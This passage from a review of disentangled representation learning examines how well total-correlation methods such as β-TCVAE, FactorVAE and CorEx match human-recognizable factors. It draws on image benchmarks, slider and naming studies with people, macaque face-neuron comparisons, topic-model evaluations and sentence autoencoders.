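Good settings transferred consistently only from dSprites to a version of dSprites with colored shapes. The study also tested whether disentangled codes help later programs learn from fewer examples, which is a practical reason for wanting them. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have this advantage.

### Do the penalties make the codes independent?

In the same benchmark, Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the penalties made the dimensions of the codes statistically independent. They encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a normal distribution to the codes and calculated its total correlation. This calculation detects only linear dependence, so a high value is strong evidence of dependence, but a low value doesn't rule out nonlinear dependence.

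As the penalty grew stronger, total correlation generally fell for codes sampled from the encoder's distributions but generally rose for the mean codes, which researchers normally use to represent images. The main exception to the rise was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means themselves. In the 2020 study's separate results for each method, the rise was large for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and milder for FactorVAE. FactorVAE's sampled codes had low total correlation on most data sets, but a stronger penalty did not seem to lower it further.

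A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the factors people inspect are independent. Cheng and colleagues accept this finding in their reply and attribute it to the encoder's noise. Keeping that noise small makes the means closer to independent, but independent means can still be mixtures of the generating factors.

Other replies concern model choice. Locatello and colleagues suggest that a method published by Duan and colleagues in 2019 may help users select stable settings without labels. Much of the later work changes the structure of the code or adds side information instead of refining the total-correlation penalty. The benchmark's procedure is still in use. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* follows it in experiments on Cars3D and 3D Shapes, with ten random starts, several penalty strengths for β-TCVAE, and labels only for evaluation.

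### Newer methods

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE now serve mainly as points of comparison, and newer methods usually score higher. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, compared β-TCVAE with four other methods. Three of these use quantized codes, which means that each part of a code must take one of a limited set of learned values.

Their own method, HRR, labels each part of the code with a fixed random vector, combines that vector with a value from a learned list, and adds the combinations together. The decoder works from this sum, and the program can use each label to recover the matching value approximately.

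The table shows scores for modularity (whether each part of the code depends on only one factor), explicitness (how easily a program can predict the factors from the code) and compactness (whether each factor is stored in only one part of the code). Each score is an average over five runs, and the maximum is 1.

| Method | 3D Shapes: modularity | 3D Shapes: explicitness | MPI3D: modularity | MPI3D: explicitness | Compactness, average of four data sets |
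|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| VQ-VAE (quantized) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| QLAE (quantized) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| HRR (quantized) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

β-TCVAE beat β-VAE in every column but was well behind the best quantized methods in modularity and explicitness. It remained competitive in compactness, where only HRR had a higher average. On Falcor3D, a set of living-room scenes with changing light and camera positions, the ordinary β-VAE had the highest modularity, 0.64, just ahead of HRR's 0.63.

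Velasquez Olivera and colleagues explain HRR's results partly by proving that the values it recovers are nearly independent for any given image when the vectors are long. This can be only part of the explanation, because the usual VAE encoder already makes the dimensions independent for any given image and often fails to disentangle them. The comparison also used labels to find the best setting for each method and data set, so the scores show what the methods can do with labels that an unsupervised user would not have.

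Other recent comparisons found similar results. The method by Jung and colleagues, described earlier, also beat several methods built on more powerful image generators. On 3D Shapes and MPI3D, its FactorVAE score was 8% higher than the second-best method's, and its DCI score was 15.7% to 21.4% higher. Swapping parts of the code between two images of 3D Shapes could change all six generating factors separately.

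In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report consistent improvements over earlier methods. Their model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step, and a penalty discourages different factors from accounting for the same part of the change. They too argue that independence alone is not enough.

The older methods still do well on some tests. In Chi and colleagues' comparison on Cars3D, FactorVAE scored 0.906 on the FactorVAE metric and β-TCVAE scored 0.855, while DAVA, a more recent VAE, scored 0.940. But Cars3D has only three generating factors, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

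A high overall score can also hide a property that the model failed to learn. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites and obtained high overall scores, but they dropped substantially when the evaluation considered particular pairs of factors. In another test, only size and hue varied. Hue is circular, since red leads through green and blue back to red, and no single dimension of the β-VAE captured all of it. The best dimension had 67% of the information needed to determine the hue, compared with 89% for a method whose codes lie on a cone. Each dimension in β-TCVAE and FactorVAE is also an ordinary number line, so circular properties should be difficult for them too.

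### From rendered scenes to photographs

The evidence becomes weaker as the images become more like ordinary photographs. Most photographs with exact labels were taken under controlled conditions, as in MPI3D, where β-TCVAE's explicitness was 0.42, about half its score on 3D Shapes. Realism may not be the main reason for the lower score, because β-TCVAE also scored lower on computer-generated scenes with more detail than 3D Shapes, with 0.65 on Falcor3D and 0.62 on Isaac3D, which shows a robot arm in a kitchen.

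Even a disentangled code cannot match a property that it does not record, and it can fail to record shape when objects are small or the background is cluttered. When Locatello and colleagues placed the dSprites shapes on patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, the reconstructions lost the shape altogether. In MPI3D, the objects are so small that their shapes were sometimes hard to make out in the reconstructions, although the other factors were clear.

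The results from 3D Shapes are a poor guide to unrestricted photographs, such as those in CelebA, because the properties of photographed scenes are correlated and nobody has a complete list of them. Even among the labelled data sets, a penalty strength that worked well on one seldom worked well on another.

The design of the network also contributes to the successes on images. Most of these autoencoders are convolutional, so they apply the same pattern detectors at every position in the image. Ver Steeg and Galstyan attributed the success of unsupervised neural networks on images to built-in assumptions of this kind. CorEx has none and ignores how an image's pixels are arranged, so they expected it to do "relatively poorly" on vision unless someone found a way to build in similar assumptions.

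## Can people recognize and use the factors?

Disentanglement scores compare a code with recorded labels, so they don't measure whether a person could work out what a dimension does. The slider study by Ross and colleagues tested this directly. Its main part used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. MNIST labels each image with its digit but not its slant, width or thickness, so nobody can calculate an ordinary disentanglement score for it.

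### Rebuilding a digit with sliders

Participants adjusted an image to match a target, using one slider for each dimension of the code. The same model generated both images. The screen showed a match score, which was the number of pixels that belonged to the digit in both images divided by the number that belonged to it in either. Participants completed the task when they reached a 75% match, and they could skip to the next target after trying for 45 seconds.

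Ross and colleagues recruited 15 online participants for each model, and each person attempted seven targets. All the models in the table had five sliders. InfoGAN, which is designed to separate the digit from the writing style without using labels, also had buttons for a discrete dimension. One version of β-TCVAE was trained with digit labels and had buttons for choosing the digit.

| Model | Share of targets completed | Difficulty rating (1 to 7) | Model's reconstruction error |
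|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 | 3.4 | 20.8 |

Comparing the VAE with the unlabelled β-TCVAE most directly tests the effect of the extra penalty on total correlation, because that penalty is the only difference between the two objectives. People completed about 50% more targets with the β-TCVAE than with the VAE. Adding human labels raised the completion rate further and made the task feel much easier.

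### Which differences survive correction?

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests. With that many tests, some differences would look significant by chance, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 435, which gives about 0.00011. Few of the results for digits meet this threshold.

The plain autoencoder and the labelled β-TCVAE differ in completion rate (p = 0.0006) and difficulty (p = 0.001), but neither difference is significant under the stricter threshold. The difference in accumulated error, which sums the mismatch between the two images over the whole attempt, is still significant (p < 0.0001).

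The evidence for the unlabelled β-TCVAE is weaker. Comparing its completion rate with the other models' in t-tests calculated from the published averages and standard deviations gives p of about 0.015 against the plain autoencoder and about 0.05 against the VAE. Its average accumulated error was no better than the plain autoencoder's (16.0 versus 15.7, in thousands), but a few participants did very badly, and its median was lower (10.5 versus 14.5). The correction for multiple tests is strict, especially when many of the tests concern related measurements, but the study only suggests that penalizing total correlation makes a code easier to use.

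The method does distinguish more extreme cases. In the dSprites test described earlier, the gap between the model controlled by the true generating factors and the plain autoencoder remains significant after correction (p = 0.0000006). The same is true on Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. There, people completed 83% of the targets with the true factors (slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase) and 34% with the autoencoder. VAEs fell in between on both data sets, with 51% on dSprites and 63% on Sinelines, but their completion rates were not significantly different from those of the other two models after correction.

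Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who completed none of the seven digit targets, partly because some people had not noticed the buttons. Of 156 participants, they kept 105. This rule favored the hardest models. With ten sliders, they kept only 42% of participants for the plain autoencoder and 88% for the labelled β-TCVAE. Among those kept, the completion rates were 0.35 and 0.71. Counting each excluded person as zero would lower these rates to about 0.15 and 0.62, so the exclusions probably made the gap look smaller.

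### Easier to understand or easier to search?

A model that can draw only a narrow range of digits might be easier to use even if its sliders make no sense, because its targets would resemble one another and a person moving sliders at random would reach a match sooner. β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error of the models in the table, which suggests it had the narrowest range.

Ross and colleagues reply that the labelled β-TCVAE reconstructs digits better than the unlabelled one, so it should be harder to search, yet people did better with it. On Sinelines, the model with the true factors can produce every curve exactly and was still the easiest to use. People also improved most consistently from early to later targets with the models that had true factors or digit labels, as we would expect if they were learning what the controls did.

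These replies show that range is not the whole explanation. They don't rule out range as the explanation for the unlabelled β-TCVAE, whose advantage over the VAE came with a much higher reconstruction error. The labelled version is also an imperfect comparison, because choosing the right digit with a button removes much of the search.

### What people called the dimensions

Ross and colleagues also watched ten students think aloud as they worked with three of the digit models. Half the students used models with five sliders and half used models with ten, and all could write a name beside each slider.

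No dimension of the five-slider autoencoder received more than one label. Every student named at least one dimension of each β-TCVAE, but they often disagreed on the names for the unlabelled version. For one dimension, students wrote "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". The labels the researchers judged consistent were "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob" for one dimension, and "6-7" and "7-6?" for another. The students had noticed the same changes, but they described one digit turning into another, not a property such as slant.

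In the version trained with digit labels, four of the five students gave the digit control nearly the same name, and all five described one slider as some kind of rotation or skew. Eight of the ten students found the unlabelled β-TCVAE easier to understand than the autoencoder, and nine found it harder to understand than the labelled version.

The unlabelled β-TCVAE, with ten sliders, isolated properties better. Three students described one dimension as thickness, and three described another as rotation or tilt. They marked three other dimensions with words such as "nothing" or "ignore", because the penalty had left those dimensions with little effect. Ross and colleagues did not run the online test on this model.

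When the students understood the sliders, they could decide which one to move and in which direction. Otherwise, they watched the match percentage and kept any change that raised it, so completing a target does not prove that a student understood the sliders. Eight of the ten students said the percentage was a poor guide to similarity.

### Why guessing one dimension failed as a test

The quiz described earlier, in which people judged one dimension from example pictures, covered both dSprites and Sinelines. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction, and some differences were the opposite of what was expected. In one version of the quiz with Sinelines, people answered 81% of the questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors.

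People could answer by finding the most similar example, without knowing what the dimension meant. One student called this "blind trust" in visual matching. The autoencoder's high and low examples were sometimes so uniform that matching was trivial. The true factors produced ambiguous questions. For example, if a wave has almost no amplitude, changing its frequency makes no visible difference. If its frequency is very low, a change in amplitude can look like a change in slope.

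The layout of the pictures mattered too. When a row of dSprites images showed a shape moving from left to right, participants had trouble with horizontal position, apparently because the shape moved in the same direction as the row. They answered almost perfectly for vertical position.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in another common test, which shows people images that strongly and weakly activate a feature, then asks which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

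### More sliders and harder images

Even with the same model, people find control harder when they have more factors to adjust. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) gave 138 people a similar task with realistic faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator. The sliders followed the main directions of variation that PCA found in the generator's latent code, with no penalty on total correlation. Participants used one to ten sliders and had to judge the match by eye because the screen showed no match percentage.

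Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and lowered people's ratings of how interpretable the individual sliders were. Small preview images along each slider reduced the number of actions, but Dang and colleagues found no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate. They recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. A code that needs dozens of factors for an ordinary photograph could therefore be hard to use even if each factor had a clear name.

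For more realistic images, much of the evidence for FactorVAE still consists of names that researchers chose themselves. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, trained FactorVAE on CelebA and examined how varying each of 24 dimensions changed 15 faces. The two authors rated the dimensions themselves. They agreed on names for 14, including smiling, skin tone and head rotation, and adopted one rater's name for two more. They considered the other eight entangled. Even among the named dimensions, one combined lighting with face width, and several concerned hair.

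In *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025), researchers trained FactorVAE on unlabeled images of materials and identified one dimension as lightness, two as hue, two as lighting direction and one as gloss. These properties are familiar, but the researchers again named the dimensions by inspecting generated images themselves. The encoder's code also worked better than the decoder, which had trouble with object shapes very different from those in training.

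In the larger recent test, Colin and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which describe part of an image with a few active features from a list of thousands. These methods do not penalize total correlation. The analysis included 377 participants, who clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The features came from six vision networks, two trained to predict human category labels and four general-purpose "foundation" models.

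Among networks of the same size, the label-trained network had the features that were easiest to locate, scoring 86 on a scale where chance is 50. The foundation models scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed more in their descriptions of the label-trained network's features. Human labels again seem to help, but human input alone cannot explain the difference, because two of the lower-scoring models learned from images paired with text.

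Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, even though its features scored lowest on location and agreement. Across the six models, features were easier to interpret when they responded to a small area of the image and when the model's broad groupings of objects resembled people's. These correlations are tentative because so few models were compared.

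Such studies are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to identify and predict two features, one for bare branches and one for water. They took 25 minutes on average to do both.

### Whose concepts should the factors match?

Marconato and colleagues argue that a list of factors is interpretable only relative to a particular person. They define the goal as a representation that lets a machine communicate with that person, so success depends on the concepts the person already has. Matching the labels in a data set may not be enough, because the people who wrote the labels may have used a familiar word differently from the person reading the explanation.

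Their account also allows for correlated concepts that people can still change separately, such as an object's color and shape. It also covers concepts that people can change separately only in groups, and concepts that influence one another. A penalty on statistical dependence does not, in general, suit any of these cases.

Correlations between human concepts also affect how researchers score the match between those concepts and learned factors. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) shows that the human labels in a widely used set of bird photographs are highly correlated. Scores that treat any dependence between factors as a fault would penalize a method for learning those labels correctly.

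Their alternative measures how well each true label predicts every other label, then how well each learned concept predicts those same labels, and penalizes the method only for the difference. If knowing a bird's wing color helps predict its breast color, a learned concept for wing color should help by the same amount. If the learned concept predicts breast color better than the true wing label does, it contains extra information, and if it predicts breast color worse, it has lost some.

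People share many concepts, so whether a factor is recognizable depends only partly on the observer. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues asked 300 people to label each of 11 dimensions that a β-VAE had learned from faces, choosing from 17 options that included "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across dimensions.

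Participants sometimes chose different but related terms, such as eye size and eye distance, so the average understates how much they saw in common. But the researchers supplied the list of names, and recognizing a suitable name is easier than thinking of one. The participants also never had to use the dimensions.

### Single neurons in macaque face areas

Higgins and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the β-VAE's dimensions resembled the responses of single neurons. They used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area of two macaques, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained the β-VAE on mirror images of the same photographs.

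For each neuron, a regression predicted its response from all the dimensions of the model's code. A neuron scored high if one dimension had most of the regression weight and low if the weight was spread across many. The β-VAE scored higher on average than an ordinary VAE, a plain autoencoder, PCA, ICA and two networks trained to recognize faces. It also scored higher than a face model built by hand from 80 landmarks on each photograph. Similarly sized groups of real neurons, when compared with the full set of 159, had scores statistically indistinguishable from the β-VAE's.

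When the researchers replaced the neurons' responses with random mixtures of them, the β-VAE's score fell sharply. This bears on the rotation problem because it suggests the model had found something close to the neurons' own axes, not just the same information in another arrangement. Across 400 β-VAEs with different settings and random starts, models with higher disentanglement scores matched single neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

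The β-VAE's code resembles the neurons' code in form, but the match is incomplete. The β-VAE's code held less information about the faces than most of the alternatives did. Only about 10% of neurons had a single dimension that explained more than half of the variation that the best hand-built model explained with all 50 of its dimensions. Soulos and Isik point out that only a handful of the neurons closely matched single dimensions. In their own comparison with brain scans of four people, FactorVAE predicted activity in two face-selective regions about as well as an ordinary VAE did, and several dimensions helped predict each region.

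The macaque result also cannot be attributed specifically to the total-correlation penalty. β-VAE penalizes total correlation only as part of a larger term, so raising β also limits how much information the code can store. Higgins and colleagues did not test β-TCVAE or FactorVAE, which would have helped separate the effect of independence from that of storing less information.

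## Do the factors found in text match topics people recognize?

CorEx suits text better than images because it can treat each word as an observed variable and ignore word order without losing the subject of a document. Each factor groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, which is roughly what people mean by a topic. But words also occur together for reasons unrelated to subject, and CorEx does not distinguish these reasons from a shared subject.

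### Twenty newsgroups

Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on 18,846 posts from twenty internet message boards. They tried to remove headers, footers and quoted replies, then kept the 10,000 most frequent words. They first used CorEx to sort the words into 100 large groups, then ran it again within each group, which produced 326 factors in total. Higher layers reduced these to 50, 10 and then 1. Most of the 326 factors were active in about 1% of the posts.

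The comparison labels were each post's newsgroup, broader category and author. Precision is the share of a factor's posts that have a given label, and recall is the share of posts with that label that the factor includes.

| What the factor picked out | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Posts containing encoded images | Perfect precision and recall |
| Posts by three frequent authors (one factor each) | Perfect match |
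| Sales of comic books | Perfect precision for the "for sale" group |
| Cryptography | 90% precision and 55% recall for the cryptography group |
| Armenia and Turkey | Nearly perfect predictor, covering a fifth of the discussion in the Middle East politics group |

If the cryptography group had 1,000 posts, its factor would pick out 550 of them, plus about 60 posts from other groups. Chance cannot explain such matches, since only about 5% of a random set of posts would come from any one group. Low recall is not necessarily a failure. The comic-book factor covers a small part of the "for sale" group, but comic books are a recognizable subject, and the factor did not pick out discussions of comics in other groups.

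These are the best examples out of 326 factors, though, and all ranked in the top 20 by a normalized measure of the correlation they explained. In Ver Steeg and Galstyan's own judgment, most of the other factors were subtopics. Some groups consisted of function words, such as "he", "his" and "him", which reflect English grammar rather than a topic.

### Why a signature can beat a topic

The factors that matched a label with perfect precision and recall identified images and three authors, not topics. Some users had posted images as encoded text, which filled their posts with unusual short strings. The author factors responded only to posts the authors had written, not to posts that mentioned their names. All three authors ended their posts with long signatures, and one of them, Gordon Banks, always included the same quotation about skepticism. The cleaning program missed many signatures because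 it looked for a single closing line set apart by a blank line or dashes.

A small calculation shows why CorEx favors such text. Suppose fifteen words each occur in 1% of posts, so that each word's occurrence has an entropy of 0.081 bits. If all fifteen belong to one author's signature, they always occur together, and a factor for that author explains 14 × 0.081 = 1.13 bits of total correlation. Now suppose the words belong to a topic that 5% of posts discuss, and each word has an independent 20% chance of appearing in each of those posts. A factor for the topic explains only 0.40 bits, although the topic covers five times as many posts.

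Authorship is a real property of a post that people can recognize, but someone looking for topics would discard the factors that track it. The objective does not distinguish these factors from the one for cryptography.

### Tying chosen words to a factor

Anchored CorEx lets the user influence a factor by fixing a chosen word's weight for it. *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation* (Reing, Kale and colleagues, 2016) tested this on the newsgroup about Christianity. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, to measure how well a topic matched the newsgroup. Without anchors, the topic containing "Jesus" and "Christian" scored 0.45. Anchoring both words raised the score to 0.55, but anchoring "Jesus" alone lowered it to 0.42. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier trained on the labels, scored 0.75.

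They also used 1,237 hospital discharge summaries that clinical experts had labelled with obesity and 15 related conditions. The table shows the chance that a topic ranks a randomly chosen patient with a given condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Anchors | Obesity topic | Sleep apnea topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.686 |
| The name of each condition | 0.762 | 0.546 |
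| A second anchor for sleep apnea | 0.757 | 0.826 |

Without anchors, the word "obesity" appeared in a topic made up of phrases such as "not fever", "not chill" and "not cough". Doctors presumably write these phrases together when they list the symptoms a patient doesn't have, so this topic resembles the newsgroup signatures.

The sleep apnea topic got worse at first because obesity is a major risk factor for sleep apnea, so terms for the two conditions occur together. Each term can belong to only one topic, and CorEx put "sleep apnea" in the obesity topic. After the researchers anchored the phrase to the sleep apnea topic, that topic gained "oxygen", "hypoxemia" and "pulmonary hypertension", along with the irrelevant "pap smear". CorEx can in principle keep correlated concepts apart, but here a person had to notice the problem and correct it.

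### Comparisons with LDA

The standard method for finding topics is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Gallagher and colleagues compared it with CorEx on the newsgroups, the clinical notes and 18,943 news articles about 21 types of disaster, and averaged the results of 30 runs.

Without anchors, CorEx topics predicted the documents' labels as well as LDA topics or better. Grouping documents by their main topic also gave purer groups with CorEx, nearly twice as pure on the disaster articles. On an automatic measure of how well a topic's words fit together, CorEx scored higher than LDA on two data sets but lower on the clinical notes. CorEx got these results from less information, since it used only whether a word occurred, while LDA used how often.

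Gallagher and colleagues then compared anchored CorEx with two versions of LDA that also accept guidance. One restricts chosen words to certain topics, and the other requires or forbids particular words to share a topic. Anchored CorEx grouped documents about as well as both of them, or better, but its topics had lower automatic coherence scores than theirs on the disaster articles. Anchoring improved how well CorEx grouped documents but did not change the coherence of its topics.

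Anchoring one topic at a time helped most with subjects that ordinary CorEx had underrepresented. On the clinical notes, it raised the F1 score for predicting a disease by about 0.1 on average and by as much as 0.3. On the disaster articles, scores improved consistently for some disaster types and got worse for others.

These gains are weak evidence that CorEx discovers human concepts. A program chose the anchors by picking the five words that had the most mutual information with each label, so the labels helped build the topics that were then tested against them. The guided versions of LDA received the same words, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't remove this problem.

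When a person supplies an anchor word, the informative part of the result is which other words CorEx groups with it. Gallagher and colleagues anchored "protest" to five topics and "riot" to five others in 869,091 tweets about the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. One "protest" topic gathered words about solidarity marches in Oakland and New York. One "riot" topic was about looted and burning stores, and another was about tear gas, rubber bullets and other police equipment. CorEx had found different ways people wrote about the two ideas.

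A concept that one person supplies can also be clear to others. *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019) tested a different anchoring method, in which users chose the anchor words. People could more easily spot a word that didn't belong in these topics than in topics from an unsupervised method, even when someone else had chosen the anchors.

### How people judge a topic

Since 2009, researchers have tested topics with a task called word intrusion. They show a person a topic's top words mixed with one word from another topic, and the person picks the word that doesn't belong. In an example from *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021), the words are "painting", "paintings", "casualties", "painter", "literary" and "poems". Most people should pick "casualties". If the words have no common theme, people can only guess. In the other common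 test, people rate a topic directly, usually on a three-point scale.

Both tests cost money and time, so most researchers use automatic coherence scores instead. A common one is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which averages the following quantity over pairs of a topic's top words:

NPMI(w, v) = log [ p(w, v) / (p(w) p(v)) ] / [ −log p(w, v) ].

Here p(w, v) is the probability that both words occur in the same document or stretch of text. The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they occur only together. In the fifteen-word example, any two words from the signature score 1, while two words from the topic score 0.48. If the program counts co-occurrence in the posts themselves, the signature gets the highest possible coherence score.

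Coherence scores are an especially weak test of CorEx, which looks for groups of words with high mutual information. The logarithm in the formula's numerator measures the same kind of dependence that mutual information averages, so a high score may show only that CorEx optimized its objective. Hoyle and colleagues raise a similar concern about neural topic models, whose representations of words already contain information about co-occurrence.

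"Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?" reviewed forty papers on neural topic models that all claimed better coherence, and found that none had included a systematic human evaluation. In its own experiments with LDA and two neural models, automatic scores showed a best model where human judgments did not. On Wikipedia articles, LDA topics had an average NPMI, an automatic coherence score, of 0.156, and those of one neural model averaged 0.256. The neural model's topic "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" was among its highest-scoring, at 0.456. LDA's "station, line, bridge, railway, trains" scored only 0.274, although far more people would recognize it.

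### CorEx topics before human judges

*Topic Discovery via Latent Space Clustering of Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2022) is one of the few studies to run a word-intrusion test on ordinary CorEx topics. It introduces TopClus, which groups words by their language-model representations, and compares it with CorEx, LDA and ETM, a neural topic model. Each method found 100 topics in *New York Times* articles and 100 in Yelp reviews. UMass and UCI are automatic coherence scores based on word co-occurrence, and higher (less negative) values are better.

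| Method | *Times*: intruders found | *Times*: UMass | *Times*: UCI | Yelp: intruders found | Yelp: UMass | Yelp: UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 53% | −3.75 | −1.76 | 47% | −4.71 | −2.47 |
| CorEx | 77% | −3.83 | −0.96 | 43% | −4.75 | −1.91 |
| ETM | 67% | −2.98 | −0.98 | 47% | −3.04 | −0.33 |
| TopClus | 93% | −2.67 | −0.45 | 87% | −1.35 | −0.27 |

On news articles, people recognized CorEx topics more easily than those of LDA or ETM, even though CorEx had the worst UMass score. On reviews, CorEx did slightly worse than both. ETM had much better automatic scores than LDA on the reviews, but people found the same share of intruders in both models' topics.

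The word lists are similarly mixed. The topic is easy to name from CorEx's closest match for sports, "baseball, championship, playing, fans, league", but not from its closest match for research, "possibility, challenge, reasons, give, planned".

Anchored CorEx fared worse in *Discriminative Topic Mining via Category-Name Guided Text Embedding* (2019). The researchers gave each method only the name of a category, such as "canada" or "desserts", and asked five graduate students whether each of the method's top ten words belonged to that category. LDA cannot use the names, so the researchers picked its most relevant topics by hand. Seeded LDA is a version of LDA that accepts starting words, and CatE is the method the paper introduces. The table gives the share of words that belonged to their category, with the automatic coherence score in parentheses.

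| Method | *Times*: locations | *Times*: topics | Yelp: food types | Yelp: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 49% (0.007) | 74% (0.027) | 21% (−0.033) | 35% (−0.197) |
| Seeded LDA | 17% (0.024) | 46% (0.031) | 19% (0.016) | 22% (0.049) |
| Anchored CorEx | 19% (0.029) | 53% (0.035) | 31% (0.025) | 25% (0.067) |
| CatE | 97% (0.049) | 97% (0.048) | 91% (0.034) | 100% (0.086) |

Anchored CorEx had higher coherence than LDA on all four sets of categories, but the students accepted fewer of its words in three. Part of LDA's advantage came from the researchers' choice of topics. CorEx also had only one anchor per category, and a single anchor had worked poorly for sleep apnea.

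The errors also suggest a more basic difference between co-occurrence and human categories. For "canada", anchored CorEx returned "sports", "games", "players", "canadian" and "coach". Most of the students rejected "sports", "games" and "players", which may well appear near "Canada" in an American newspaper but aren't specific to it. CatE returned "ontario", "toronto", "quebec", "montreal" and "ottawa". It learns representations that separate the named categories and searches for words more specific than the category name, so its objective is much closer to what the students were judging.

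### Newer topic methods

Many recent comparisons involve BERTopic, which uses a language model to represent documents as lists of numbers, groups similar documents and then picks out each group's distinctive words. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) found no dominant way to evaluate BERTopic in a sample of the literature. The choice of evaluation method matters because automatic scores can favor LDA, an older method. *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025) reports best coherence scores of 0.543 for LDA and 0.341 for BERTopic on more than 24,000 Belgian Dutch texts.

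In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested six methods, including LDA and BERTopic but not CorEx, on 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science. They collected almost 4,000 judgments from ten philosophy students. Word intrusion results did not always agree with automatic coherence scores. The researchers suggest that counting word co-occurrence only within a specialized collection may not be enough, and that coherence scores could also draw on general knowledge of language.

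They also introduced a test of whether topics are distinct, in which a person sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. The results seemed to follow an automatic diversity score, which measures how few top words the topics share. That score is useless for the usual text version of CorEx, which always gets a perfect result because it places every word in exactly one topic. If CorEx split one subject into two topics, the score wouldn't reveal it, but the human test might, because people could judge that the eight words come from one topic.

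Language models can also produce topics directly. *Prompting Large Language Models for Topic Modeling* (2023) compared one such method, PromptTopic, with BERTopic on three data sets, including the twenty newsgroups, and found comparable automatic scores. The study also included a word-intrusion test, because low coherence scores do not necessarily mean poor topics. That test did not include CorEx either, so the evidence on how people judge CorEx topics still comes mainly from the older studies.

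### Total-correlation autoencoders on sentences

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE look for properties of individual sentences, such as tense, and not for groups of words. Mercatali and Freitas (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, trained both on 37,000 simple sentences with nine generating factors, including tense, negation, gender and whether the subject is singular. They changed one dimension of the code at a time and read the decoded sentences. A factor counted as separated only if it changed and everything else stayed the same. They also calculated the mutual information gap for these sentences and for Yelp reviews, where a grammar program had labelled five of the factors.

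| Model | Factors separated, out of 9 | Gap, simple sentences | Gap, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 4 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 6 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| FactorVAE | 7 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| DCTC (discrete) | 8 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Penalizing total correlation helped by one measure but not the other. The researchers read the sentences and found that β-TCVAE and FactorVAE separated more factors than β-VAE, but both had smaller gaps. Results on simple sentences also didn't always hold for real ones. When Mercatali and Freitas used the codes to change a sentence's tense, FactorVAE succeeded 71% of the time on the simple sentences and 23% on the reviews.

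The researchers' own model, DCTC, uses discrete variables. They specified in advance how many factors there were and how many values each one had, such as three for tense, so the model didn't have to learn that part of the structure from the text.

DCTC's success is also hard to attribute to independence. Its objective penalizes the gap between the code's total correlation and a target that rises from 0 to 30 during training. Nine variables of these sizes cannot have a total correlation above about 6.4 nats, so late in training the objective as written rewards dependence.

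Text is harder than images partly because it has discrete properties, such as tense. A dot can move gradually across a picture, and a slightly misplaced dot still overlaps the original, while no sentence is halfway between "attended" and "will attend". A continuous dimension that encodes tense has to divide its range into regions, and small changes within a region have no visible effect.

Text decoders can also write plausible sentences while ignoring the code, because they usually predict each word from the words before it. Training then makes the code match the prior for every sentence, which researchers call posterior collapse. A penalty on total correlation does not prevent this, since a code of pure noise already satisfies it.

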